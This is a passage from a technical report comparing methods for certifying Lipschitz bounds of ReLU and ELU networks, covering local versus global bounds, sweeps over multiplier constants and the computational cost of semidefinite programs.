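For networks at the other extreme, even the norm product is close to the true constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* examines what separates the two cases. For a single square weight matrix followed by an activation, the norm product is exact for generic weights and biases, because some input puts every neuron at its steepest slope at once. With a second weight matrix, the norm product may no longer be exact. The paper constructs one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with $d$ neurons and norm product $d$ whose Lipschitz constant is either 0 or at least proportional to $d$, depending only on the biases.

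In this construction, half the neurons have output weight 1 and half have $-1$. Their outputs cancel everywhere if the biases are equal, but not if different biases make them switch on at different places. Better multipliers cannot close this gap, because the LipSDP matrix does not contain the biases.

Poorly conditioned weight matrices, which stretch some directions much more than others, also loosen the norm-product bound. The paper analyses this for a deep network with no activation function whose weight matrices multiply to the identity. The true Lipschitz constant is then 1, and the norm product equals 1 exactly when every weight matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. Minimising the norm product over all such factorisations leads to the same matrices. The paper therefore argues that penalising the norm product makes it tight in networks with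 many spare parameters, because they can lower it during training without changing the function they compute.

The proof covers only networks without activations, and the evidence for nonlinear ones is indirect. The paper's MNIST experiments compared ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the norm product against Sandwich, an architecture whose weights satisfy the LipSDP condition by construction. The penalised networks reached slightly lower training losses than Sandwich when the permitted Lipschitz bound was about 60 or more, but 7.5 times higher losses when it was 10. This suggests that when the permitted bound is strict, penalising the norm product still keeps a network's actual Lipschitz constant well below it.

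The optimiser also affects the gap between ECLipsE and the norm product. According to the paper, the gap almost disappears once the neurons are rescaled in networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The MNIST networks in Syed and Hu's comparison were trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the gains of 3 to 8 percent may not carry over to networks trained in other ways.

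The bounds from ECLipsE-Fast and both versions of LipSDP lie between the true constant and the norm product, so the order of the rules in the chain stops mattering as the norm product approaches the true constant. GC and GCS are not in the chain, but with $c=1$ they give the same bound as ECLipsE-Fast if every weight matrix is a multiple of a square orthogonal matrix, because each layer matrix is then a multiple of the identity. Shift, the best rule on the trained MNIST networks, gives no bound for such a network.

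## How the input region changes the bound and the choice

The closed-form rules compared so far use only the network's weights, so restricting the inputs to some region changes neither their bounds nor their ranking. The dependence on the input domain that Syed and Hu assert can be indirect at most, because a network trained on different inputs has different weights.

The input region matters when a method uses it to narrow the range of possible activation slopes. The resulting bound is local, so it is valid only for inputs in that region. The region can also affect how we measure distance between inputs, and this too can change how the rules rank.

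### A two-neuron example

The example network with output weights $(1,-1)$ is $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. Its Lipschitz constant over all inputs is 2, set by the region where only the first neuron is active. Where both neurons are active, $f$ equals $x_1-x_2$ and the constant is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.414.

If the inputs are restricted to the ball of radius $r$ around $(1,1)$, the first neuron receives values in $2\pm2r$ and the second receives values in $2\pm\sqrt2\,r$. When $r$ is below 1, both intervals are positive, so both slopes are 1 and the bound is the norm of the combined weight matrix $W_2W_1$, which is $\sqrt2$. When $r$ is between 1 and $\sqrt2$, only the first neuron can switch off. The local Lipschitz constant is still $\sqrt2$, and the best multipliers for these slopes certify it. Once $r$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, the ball contains inputs where only the first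 neuron is active, and the local constant is 2, the same as the global one.

### How ECLipsE-Gen-Local works

ECLipsE-Gen-Local (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies this reasoning to deep networks. For a ball with a given centre and radius $r$, it repeats four steps at each hidden layer.

1. It reads a certified bound for each neuron from the diagonal of the layer matrix: $\sqrt{\Gamma_k(i,i)}$ for neuron $i$.
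2. It runs the centre through the network to find the value $v_i$ that enters the neuron there. Over the whole ball, the value stays within $v_i\pm r\sqrt{\Gamma_k(i,i)}$.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that interval. For ReLU these are both 1 if the interval is positive, both 0 if it is negative, and 0 and 1 if it contains zero.
4. It puts these slopes into a more general form of the LipSDP inequality, chooses the layer's multipliers, and computes the recursion matrix for the next layer.

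The first layer needs no slope information, because $\Gamma_1=W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$ contains only weights. Each later layer uses slope intervals already proved for the layers before it. The second step also uses the biases, which do not enter the global bounds.

To write the fourth step in this report's notation, let $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ be the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slopes. The recursion becomes

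$$X_k=M_k+2W_k^{\mathsf T}\alpha_k\beta_k\Lambda_kW_k,$$

$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k(\alpha_k+\beta_k)\,W_kX_k^{-1}W_k^{\mathsf T}(\alpha_k+\beta_k)\Lambda_k .$$

With $\alpha_k=0$ and $\beta_k=I$, this is the earlier recursion. If the lower slope is positive, $X_k$ contains the multipliers $\Lambda_k$, which are not yet chosen, so using a rule such as ECLipsE-Fast requires ignoring the lower slope.

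Two variants, Local-Acc and Local-Fast, solve a small semidefinite program at each layer that accounts for the next weight matrix. Local-Acc gives every neuron its own multiplier, while Local-Fast uses one per layer. If a neuron's slope is fixed, its multiplier can grow without limit and still be optimal, which can cause numerical problems in the solver. Local-Acc therefore leaves such neurons out of the optimisation and afterwards gives them a large multiplier, which in the experiments was 100 times the average of the others. If every slope in a layer is fixed, the layer is linear, and the practical version of the algorithm merges it with the next one.

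Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope intervals never worsen the best bound the general inequality can give. The proof compares optimal multipliers, so it does not cover methods that choose multipliers layer by layer.

Anyone implementing the third step should derive the slopes themselves, because two of the paper's printed formulas are wrong. For tanh on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the printed upper slope is 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. For ELU, which equals $\gamma(e^x-1)$ for negative $x$ and $x$ otherwise, the printed lower slope is $\gamma$, but the slope falls towards zero as $x$ decreases. Both errors make the slope range too narrow, which can invalidate the certificate. The code probably does not use the printed ELU formula. With the common choice $\gamma=1$, that formula would make every neuron linear and the bound the same at every radius, but the published ELU bounds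 vary with the radius.

### The closed-form variant

Local-CF avoids the semidefinite programs by replacing every lower slope with 0, at least for activations whose slopes are never negative. Then $X_k=M_k$, and the ECLipsE-Fast formula applies to a rescaled layer matrix:

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}(\beta_k\Gamma_k\beta_k)}\,I .$$

Widening the interval in this way loosens the bound only a little if the lower slope was already near zero. It loosens the bound a lot for a ReLU neuron that is active throughout the region, since an exact slope of 1 becomes the full interval $[0,1]$. For the ball of radius 1.2 around $(1,1)$, Local-CF treats both neurons as if they could switch off and returns 2.430, the global ECLipsE-Fast bound, although the local constant is 1.414.

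Local-CF can even be looser than ECLipsE-Fast. In the ball of radius 1 around $(0,-2)$, the second neuron is always off and $f$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$. Local-CF gives

$$\Lambda_1=\tfrac14I,\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad L\le\sqrt{4+2}=2.449,$$

compared with 2.430 for all inputs. The extra 2 under the root comes from a neuron whose output never changes. It appears because Local-CF gives both neurons the same multiplier.

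The remedy is to delete neurons that are off throughout the region before computing the multipliers. The other closed-form rules can use the region in the same way, by replacing $\Gamma_k$ with $\beta_k\Gamma_k\beta_k$, because their feasibility proofs apply to any layer matrix. The hand calculation below uses the same sweep constants as before: 1.3 for SN, 1 for GC and GCS, and 1.7 for Shift.

| Rule | All inputs | Ball of radius 1 around $(0,-2)$, off neuron deleted |
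|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2.037 | no bound |
| SN | 2.196 | 2.097 |
| GC | 2.374 | 2.000 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.430 | 2.000 |
| GCS | 2.486 | 2.000 |

GCS gave the loosest bound and now gives an exact one. Shift was the tightest but now fails, because a layer with one remaining neuron has a diagonal layer matrix. So the input region can reverse the order of the closed-form rules, but only after we use it to narrow the slopes.

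### Results at a fixed radius

Xu and Sivaranjani first tested random networks with five inputs and two outputs on a ball of radius 1. These included 20 small ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons each. The small networks with 40 neurons per layer had these bounds:

| Layers | ECLipsE-Fast (global) | Local-CF | Local-Fast | Local-Acc | LipSDP-Neuron (global) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
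| 5 | 8.69 | 7.89 | 5.43 | 4.57 | 3.77 |
| 10 | 8.76 | 7.80 | 3.67 | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| 15 | 33.46 | 31.83 | 10.76 | 6.21 | 3.91 |
| 20 | 50.76 | 42.77 | 9.75 | 0.17 | 3.19 |
| 25 | 75.14 | 62.42 | 10.07 | 1.32 | 2.11 |

Local-CF was never looser than ECLipsE-Fast on the 20 networks, and its median improvement was about 13 percent. Local-Acc was looser than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound on 11 of them, even though it used more information about the inputs. LipSDP-Neuron optimises all layers together, and at this radius that often tightened the bound more than narrower slope ranges did. On the other nine networks Local-Acc was tighter, sometimes by a factor of several thousand.

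These random networks differ from those in the 2024 experiments. At 20 layers, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is about 0.01 times the norm product, which matches the previous section's calculation for zero-mean weights.

For the 20-layer network in the table, LipSDP-Neuron took 51 seconds, Local-Acc 32, Local-Fast 18, Local-CF 0.28 and ECLipsE-Fast 0.03. The gap between LipSDP-Neuron and the local methods widens with depth, because the local methods' running time grows only linearly with the number of layers.

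The larger networks used ELU and had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. LipSDP was too slow to run on a whole network of this size, so Xu and Sivaranjani split each network into ten-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron gave a bound of 443 and Local-Acc gave 0.00005. With 50 layers of the same width, LipSDP-Neuron gave 1,086 and Local-Acc gave 1,902.

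This all-or-nothing pattern holds across the whole set. Local-Acc gave a bound below 0.01 on 12 of the 20 large networks and between 55 and about 37,000 on the other eight. Feedback between layers is a likely cause. Narrow slope intervals in one layer lower the diagonal of the next layer matrix, which narrows the next layer's intervals. If the early intervals are too wide, the ranges grow with depth and the later slopes stay almost unrestricted. Local-CF had no such collapses and improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 4 to 58 percent.

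### Shrinking the region

In the second experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius of the input region around a fixed centre. The networks had 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations with a slope of 0.01 for negative values. They compared the bounds with the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, at the centre. Where the network is differentiable, this norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For the five-layer network, the Jacobian norm was 0.235 and the norm product was 67.0.

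| Radius | Local-CF | Local-Fast | Local-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.03 | 13.80 | 12.21 |
| 1 | 20.70 | 12.47 | 9.18 |
| 1/5 | 15.21 | 6.86 | 1.61 |
| 1/25 | 11.51 | 3.29 | 0.946 |
| 1/125 | 10.88 | 0.824 | 0.304 |
| 1/625 | 10.29 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 1/3125 | 10.27 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

At the two smallest radii, Local-Acc and Local-Fast match the Jacobian norm to three digits, so no certificate could be noticeably tighter. Local-CF levels off at more than 40 times that norm, as expected, because it treats every active neuron as if it could switch off.

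Depth makes the change more abrupt. With 60 layers, the Local-Acc bound fell from about $9\times10^{11}$ at radius 1/5 to $3\times10^{-5}$ at radius 1/25. The Jacobian norm was $6\times10^{-6}$. Local-CF remained at $6\times10^{13}$ even at the smallest radius.

Xu and Sivaranjani describe the bounds as falling monotonically as the radius shrinks, but in their 30-layer results Local-Acc gave a smaller bound at radius 1/125 (0.00211) than at radius 1/625 (0.00221). The larger ball contains the smaller one, so 0.00211 is a valid bound for both.

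### Choosing between local and global bounds

For large regions, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods, which take less computation and give nearly the same bound as local ones. They recommend local methods for small and moderate regions, such as those around a single image. Their results suggest that what counts as small depends on the network. A radius of 1 was small enough for a local method to help on some 70-layer networks but too large on some five-layer ones. A global bound is valid in every region, so anyone who runs a local method can still use the global bound if it is tighter.

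If there is only time for a closed-form rule, Local-CF is a modest improvement on ECLipsE-Fast, but it can't replace Local-Fast or Local-Acc on a small ball. On the network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, Local-CF took 3.4 seconds, Local-Fast about 6 minutes and Local-Acc about 24 minutes.

A robustness certificate needs one more step, because a bound computed for radius $r$ says nothing about changes larger than $r$. If $L_r$ is the local bound, the certified radius is

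$$\min\!\Big(r,\ \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L_r}\Big),$$

and one can try several values of $r$ and keep the best result. Xu and Sivaranjani did this for 20 MNIST images with Local-Fast, on a network with three hidden layers trained to have small derivatives. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, compared with 0.0020 from the norm product, a factor of 6.1.

Most of that gain would remain without local information. At radius 1/2, Local-Fast gave the same bound of 59.96 for all 20 images, so at that size the choice of region made no difference. The norm product was 236.4, 3.9 times as large. Narrowing the region accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.6. The certificates may still be far from the true robustness. Attacks that could change each test image by up to 1/2, about 40 times the mean certified radius, altered the network's prediction on only 4.25 percent of the images.

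In feedback control, a local bound also needs a proof that the system never leaves the region. Wang and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming only that the activation slopes lie in $[0,1]$ for all inputs.

### Local bounds in the maximum norm

Some earlier work on local bounds measured an input change by the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest sum of the absolute partial derivatives. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, which finds the local constant exactly by treating each neuron's on or off state as an integer variable.

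Bound propagation is faster but inexact. It starts with the output weights and works backwards, bounding the partial derivatives with respect to each layer. At a neuron that may be on or off, it multiplies a derivative $J$ by an unknown slope between 0 and 1, so the product lies between $\min(J,0)$ and $\max(J,0)$. Older methods replaced these limits with constants. A 2022 version used linear functions of $J$ instead, which preserve more of the dependence between layers. This version could also split the problem into cases and bound each one separately.

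Experiments from 2022 compared these methods on small ReLU classifiers with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per layer.

| Layers | LipMIP | Bound propagation with case splitting | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.42 (7 s) | 15.42 (5 s) | 25.88 (10 s) |
| 4 | 12.32 (382 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 24.57 (29 s) |
| 8 | 18,938 (stopped at 1,000 s) | 30.32 (60 s) | 49.00 (1,827 s) |

LipMIP is exact only if it finishes. At eight layers it did not finish, and the bound it had reached was useless. On a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, propagation with case splitting gave a bound of 15.49 at radius 0.01 and 32.70 at radius 0.2. LipSDP's bound is global, so it was 27.27 at both radii, and here too it was tighter on the larger region.

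### Why rankings do not carry over between norms

LipSDP bounds Euclidean changes, and converting its bound to the maximum norm can loosen it by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs. For the classifiers above, $\sqrt n$ is 4, and for MNIST images it is 28. These factors are much larger than the gaps of a few percent between closed-form rules, so a ranking of bounds in one norm is weak evidence for their ranking in the other.

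Restricting the input region can also lower the Lipschitz constant in one norm but not in the other. In the two-neuron example, the gradient of $f$ is $(1,-1)$ where both neurons are active, $(2,0)$ where only the first is, and $(-1,-1)$ where only the second is. These gradients have Euclidean lengths 1.414, 2 and 1.414, but the absolute values of their entries sum to 2 in every case. Restricting the inputs to the region where both neurons are active therefore lowers the Euclidean constant from 2 to 1.414 and leaves the maximum-norm constant at 2.

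Even a change of units can reorder the rules. Take output weights $(2,1)$ and suppose that the inputs of interest vary twice as much in $x_2$ as in $x_1$. One might then measure $x_2$ in units twice as large, which doubles the second column of $W_1$. A hand calculation with $c=1$ gives these global bounds:

| | Original units | $x_2$ in doubled units |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 5.099 | 5.385 |
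| GCS | 5.099 | 5.512 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.107 | 5.520 |
| GC | 5.187 | 5.456 |

GC is the loosest of the three in the original units and the tightest in the new ones, although the function has not changed.

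## Sweeping one constant and keeping the smallest bound

The tightest rule can change with the weights, the input region and the units, but each closed-form bound takes so little computation that one can try them all, as Syed and Hu recommend. Their heuristic uses the same sweep constant in every layer, searches over that constant for each rule, and reports the smallest bound it finds. The steps below follow this heuristic, with a safeguard added as the first step.

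1. Compute the norm product and the ECLipsE-Fast bound.
2. For each of SN, GC, GCS and Shift, list the constants to try within the rule's allowed range.
3. For every rule and constant, run the recursion through the whole network and record the bound.
4. Report the smallest number from steps 1 and 3, together with the rule and constant that produced it.

Each run takes about as long as one run of ECLipsE-Fast, and trying 20 constants for each of the four rules takes 81 runs, including ECLipsE-Fast itself. Based on Xu and Sivaranjani's timings, these would take about 15 seconds for a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons and about 21 minutes for one with 50 layers of 1,000. Their slower method, ECLipsE, took 189 seconds on the first network and more than 30 minutes on one with 50 layers of only 300 neurons. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. They also share the first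 layer matrix, $W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$, which contains no multipliers.

### Why the smallest number is still a proof

Each of the 81 certified bounds is at least the Lipschitz constant, so the smallest is too. It needs no correction of the kind used when picking the lowest of 81 statistical estimates, which is the one most likely to be too low by chance. One can therefore look at the results, try more values of the swept constant where the bound seems to be falling, and stop at any time. Only numerical error can invalidate the result, because rounding can make a bound too small, and taking the minimum makes that bound more likely to be chosen.

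Including ECLipsE-Fast guarantees that the result is no looser than the norm product. It has its own entry because a grid for SN may not contain exactly 1. The norm product is then redundant in theory, but it is still a useful check. If the ECLipsE-Fast bound is larger, the code contains a mistake or has run into numerical trouble. The norm product also guards against methods that lack this guarantee. When Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, which optimises the multipliers iteratively, it returned numbers up to 2.6 million times the norm product on 50-layer networks.

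The choice of rule mattered on very deep networks when Wang and colleagues bounded the incremental gain of feedback loops, meaning how strongly a loop can amplify the difference between two disturbances. With 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, ECLipsE needed more than an hour and LipDiff ran out of memory, so only the closed-form rules gave a certificate. In the small-gain test on their first example, SN's certificate led to a gain bound of 10.61, Shift's to 9.53, and those of GC and GCS to 7.61.

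In practice, the smallest Lipschitz bound was a good guide to the best result in the less conservative test, though this is not guaranteed. Across 12 synthetic cases and a spacecraft docking controller, the four rules ranked in the same order in both tests, apart from ties. GC was best or tied for best on the synthetic networks, and Shift was best on the trained docking controller.

### The constants in the published experiments

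Syed and Hu used these constants for the bounds in the earlier section on weights, depth and width.

| Rule | Allowed range | Trained MNIST networks | Deep random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN | 0 to 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GC | 0 to 2 | 1.99 | 1.0 |
| GCS | 0 to 2 | 1.99 | 1.0 |
| Shift | above 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

They add that changing the constant to 1.3 made the bounds larger on the deep random networks, and conclude that the best value for SN depends heavily on the network. The values for SN and Shift are consistent with each other, since the two rules are nearly the same at both pairs of constants.

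The paper does not report which constants Syed and Hu tried, how finely they searched, or whether they used a grid or bisection. It gives no figures for the bounds at 1.3 on the random networks. All four MNIST networks share one set of constants, although the best constant probably differs between them. For the deep networks, the only explanation given is that larger networks needed "a simpler choice". The published bounds are valid, but a full sweep that includes these constants could therefore lower them and might change which rule is tightest.

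GC's constant of 1.99 is especially suspect because it lies at the end of the allowed range. The search may have stopped there because of the limit of 2, which is stricter than necessary for some layers, and not because the bound had reached its minimum.

A small change to the rule makes the whole feasible range available. Let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix of GC's multipliers at $c=1$, and let $\mu_k$ be the largest eigenvalue of $D_k\Gamma_k$, which is at most 1. The multipliers

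$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c}{\mu_k}\,D_k$$

satisfy the feasibility condition exactly when $c$ is between 0 and 2. The same correction works for GCS. It requires one largest eigenvalue per layer, so it gives up the speed advantage that these two rules have over SN, but it also puts the constants of the three rules on the same scale. No published experiment has tested it.

### Why a constant above 1 can be costly in a deep network

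SN's constant of 1.3 helped on networks with two hidden layers but hurt on networks with up to 99. A short derivation, again unpublished, shows how this can happen.

Take one layer matrix with largest eigenvalue $\sigma$, and consider the direction of an eigenvalue $g=x\sigma$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. SN's recursion matrix divided by ECLipsE-Fast's is, in that direction,

$$\frac{c\,(2-cx)}{2-x}.$$

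For $c$ between 1 and 2, this ratio falls from $c$ at $x=0$ to $2c-c^2$ at $x=1$. SN therefore gains in directions the layer matrix hardly stretches and loses in the direction it stretches most.

The gains and losses can accumulate from layer to layer. Multiplying ECLipsE-Fast's layer matrix by a factor divides its next recursion matrix by the same factor, and a smaller layer matrix never makes that recursion matrix smaller. Applying the ratio above at each of $l$ hidden layers then gives

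$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{Fast}}}{c^{\,l}}\ \le\ \gamma_{\text{SN}}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma_{\text{Fast}}}{(2c-c^2)^{\,l}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the squared bound. At $c=1.3$, the largest possible loss is a factor of $1/0.91=1.099$ per layer in the squared bound. The table shows the corresponding limits for the bound itself.

| Constant in every layer | Largest loss, 2 hidden layers | Largest loss, 100 hidden layers |
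|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1.1 | 1% | 65% |
| 1.2 | 4% | factor of 7.7 |
| 1.3 | 10% | factor of 112 |

On a network with two hidden layers, setting the constant to 1.3 could give a bound anywhere from 10 percent looser to 23 percent tighter than ECLipsE-Fast's. On Syed and Hu's MNIST networks, the bounds were 2 to 7 percent tighter.

The full loss occurs only if the most-stretched directions of consecutive layers line up. In the deep random networks, the weights were almost certainly nearly all positive, so these directions nearly line up and a constant of 1.3 should come close to the maximum loss. This agrees with Syed and Hu's remark that the bounds got larger.

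A deep network does not always need a constant near 1. If the weights have mean zero, the direction that one layer stretches most is a random direction for the next, and the gains in the other directions can outweigh the loss. Repeating the earlier random-matrix calculation for wide square layers of this kind gives a best common constant of about 1.4. With that constant, the SN bound shrinks relative to ECLipsE-Fast's by about 8 percent per hidden layer, or a factor of about 5 over 20 layers. Both bounds are still far too loose on such networks, but a sweep limited to values near 1 would miss the improvement.

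### Sweeping the two-neuron example

For the example layer with $\Gamma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$, you can find each rule's best constant by hand. The table gives the lowest bound for each of the three sets of output weights, with the constant in brackets.

| | $W_2=(1,1)$ | $W_2=(1,-1)$ | $W_2=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN | 3.196 (1.01) | 2.090 (1.62) | 5.107 (1.00) |
| GC | 3.162 (1.00) | 2.016 (1.66) | 5.186 (1.02) |
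| GCS | 3.234 (1.03) | 2.143 (1.62) | 5.099 (1.00) |
| Shift | 3.171 (3.52) | 2.025 (1.51) | 5.135 (3.55) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.162 | 2.000 | 5.099 |

The output weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ point almost along the direction that the layer matrix stretches most, so SN's bound is smallest with a constant near 1. The weights $(1,-1)$ point mostly along the other eigenvector, and a constant of 1.62 lowers SN's bound from 2.430 to 2.090.

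The sweep also changes the ranking of the rules, so a comparison at fixed constants can reflect the constants as much as the rules. With the earlier fixed constants, Shift gave the tightest bound for $(1,-1)$, at 2.037 against 2.374 for GC. When each rule uses its best constant, GC is slightly tighter. For $(1,1)$, Shift goes from the loosest bound, 3.837, to the second tightest, 3.171.

The best constant for Shift is about 3.5 on two of the three outputs, so a grid that stops at 2 because the other rules stop there would miss it.

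### Grid search or bisection

Syed and Hu suggest either grid search or bisection. Bisection compares the bound at two neighbouring constants, discards the side where the bound rises, and repeats. It needs fewer runs than grid search, but it can fail if the bound has more than one local minimum.

With one hidden layer, the smallest feasible $\gamma$ has no separate local minima as $c$ varies. The LipSDP matrix inequality is linear in the multipliers and $\gamma$, so the average of two feasible points is also feasible. The smallest $\gamma$ for given multipliers is therefore a convex function of those multipliers. SN, GC and GCS multiply a fixed set of multipliers by $c$, so varying $c$ moves along a straight line, and the function remains convex along that line.

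Shift's multipliers are not linear in $c$, but their inverses are. Write $P=\Lambda_1^{-1}$. The squared bound is the largest value, over unit vectors $u$, of

$$y^{\mathsf T}(2P-\Gamma_1)^{-1}y,\qquad y=P\,W_2^{\mathsf T}u .$$

Expressions of the form $y^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}y$ are jointly convex in $y$ and $A$. Here both are linear in $c$, so bisection is also safe for Shift.

In deeper networks, changing $c$ in the first layer also changes the layer matrices from which the rule computes all later multipliers. The multipliers then follow a curve, and the argument fails. A network with two hidden layers and diagonal weights shows that the problem is real:

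$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=(0,\,1).$$

As $c$ increases from 1, SN's bound falls from 1.418 to 1.303 at $c=1.33$, rises to 1.340 at $c=1.50$, and then falls to 1.081 at $c=1.74$. The peak occurs where the largest eigenvalue of the second layer matrix passes from one neuron to the other. A downhill search that starts at ECLipsE-Fast's value of $c=1$ stops at the first minimum, $c=1.33$. No choice of $c$ brings SN's bound close to the exact Lipschitz constant here. Without biases, the network computes $0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, so the exact constant is 0.2, which GC gives with $c=1$.

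A sensible compromise is to run a coarse grid over the whole range and then bisect around its lowest point. For deep networks, the grid has to be finer near 1. When the layers line up, keeping the loss below 1 percent requires a constant within about $\sqrt{0.02/l}$ of 1, which is 0.1 for two hidden layers and 0.014 for 100. The bound is still valid if the search misses the best constant, but it is looser than it could be.

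### Averaging two certificates

If two runs, perhaps with different rules, have each produced a complete set of multipliers, we can also average the two sets layer by layer and rerun the recursion with the averages fixed. By convexity, the new squared bound is at most the average of the two old squared bounds, and it can be smaller than both.

Take the example layer with output weights $(4,3)$, for which the true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{130}$, or 11.402.

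| | Multipliers | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | (0.191, 0.191) | 11.420 |
| GC with $c=1$ | (0.167, 0.250) | 11.442 |
| Average of the two | (0.179, 0.220) | 11.403 |

The best multipliers for this output are $(0.182, 0.214)$, which lie between those of the two rules. The average removes more than 90 percent of ECLipsE-Fast's excess over the true constant.

The version of the inequality in Wang and colleagues is linear in the multipliers and $1/\gamma$, which gives a stronger guarantee. The averaged certificate's $1/\gamma$ is at least the average of the other two, so even if one certificate is extremely loose, averaging at most doubles the squared bound of the other. The weights need not be equal. The squared bound is convex along the line between two finished certificates at any depth, so bisection on the mixing weight is safe even where bisection on $c$ is not.

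Averaging finished certificates differs from Syed and Hu's suggestion, which is to interpolate between the inverse multipliers of two rules during the recursion. Interpolating at one layer changes the layer matrices that follow, so the result is valid but the guarantee about the average does not apply. Averaging finished certificates requires storing every layer's multipliers, but for 100 layers of 100 neurons these take no more memory than one weight matrix.

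### A separate constant for each layer

Using one constant for all layers keeps the search one-dimensional. Trying every combination of 20 values per layer would take 400 runs per rule for two hidden layers, which is still feasible for the MNIST networks. With ten hidden layers, it would take about $10^{13}$ runs per rule.

For SN, separate constants cannot give a smaller bound than LipSDP-Layer does. On every random network for which LipSDP-Layer finished in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, its bound was within 1 percent of ECLipsE-Fast's, so separate constants would have barely tightened the ECLipsE-Fast bound. There is more room for improvement on the trained networks, where a common constant alone tightened the bound by up to 7 percent.

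The last hidden layer is the easiest place to use a separate constant. The recursion up to that layer runs once, and each new constant then requires only the final step. The layer matrix is already fixed, so the squared bound is convex in this constant for all four rules, and bisection can reliably find the minimum. This search also accounts for the output weights, which are part of the final step but are left out of the formulas for the multipliers.

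Extending the search to earlier layers quickly increases the computing time. Changing layer $k$ means recomputing every layer after it, so one pass from the last hidden layer back to the first, with 20 values per layer, takes about as much computation as $10(l+1)$ full runs. For 99 hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 1,000 runs, or about 190 seconds on Xu and Sivaranjani's timings. ECLipsE takes the same time on that network and gives a tighter bound than any the closed-form rules have given there.

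## Optimising the multipliers instead of choosing a formula

ECLipsE can beat a long search over constants because it optimises all the multipliers of a layer together. When it reaches hidden layer $k$, the matrices $M_k$ and $\Gamma_k$ are already fixed. It then chooses $\Lambda_k$ to make the largest eigenvalue of the next layer matrix, $\Gamma_{k+1}$, as small as possible. Xu and Sivaranjani show that this means solving

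$$\max_{\Lambda_k,\,c}\ c \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k\ \succeq\ c\,W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{k+1},$$

after which the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma_{k+1}$ is $1/c$. The constraint is quadratic in $\Lambda_k$, but a Schur complement turns it into a linear one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\Lambda_k-c\,W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{k+1} & \Lambda_kW_k\\ W_k^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_k & M_k\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

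This is a semidefinite program with one row for each neuron in layers $k-1$ and $k$, however deep the network is.

### Why looking one layer ahead can miss the optimum

ECLipsE does not change $\Lambda_k$ after moving to the next layer. A small example, calculated by hand, shows how much this can loosen the bound. The first layer is again $W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the second hidden layer has the identity as its weight matrix, and the output weights are $(1,4)$.

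| Method | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron (also the true constant) | 7.211 |
| GC with $c=1$ | 7.953 |
| ECLipsE | 8.310 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.680 |
| Norm product | 9.435 |

At the first layer, ECLipsE must choose multipliers to suit the direction that $\Gamma_1$ stretches most, because the identity matrix passes every direction on equally. The only pair that does this is ECLipsE-Fast's, $(0.191, 0.191)$. But the output depends mostly on the second neuron, and ECLipsE uses the output weights only at the second layer. With the first pair already fixed, the best bound it can reach is 8.310. GC gives a tighter bound here without a solver.

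The loss was at most about 1 percent on Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, but these networks are a favourable case for a method that looks only one layer ahead. Their weights are almost certainly nearly all positive, so consecutive layers emphasise nearly the same direction.

### What the solvers cost

Xu and Sivaranjani estimate the computation required using the rule that a semidefinite program with $A$ rows and $B$ unknowns takes on the order of $A^3+A^2B^2$ operations. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, this gives the following estimates.

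| Method | Problems to solve | Rows and unknowns in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | about $nm$ of each | $O(n^4m^4)$ |
| ECLipsE | $n$ | about $m$ of each | $O(nm^4)$ |
| ECLipsE-Fast | none | | $O(nm^3)$ |

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation required by LipSDP by 16 and that required by ECLipsE by 2. Doubling the width multiplies both by 16. The measured running times for ECLipsE roughly follow this scaling. With 80 neurons per layer, going from 20 to 100 layers increased its running time from 28 to 157 seconds. With 50 layers, going from 150 to 200 neurons per layer increased it from 6 to 23 minutes.

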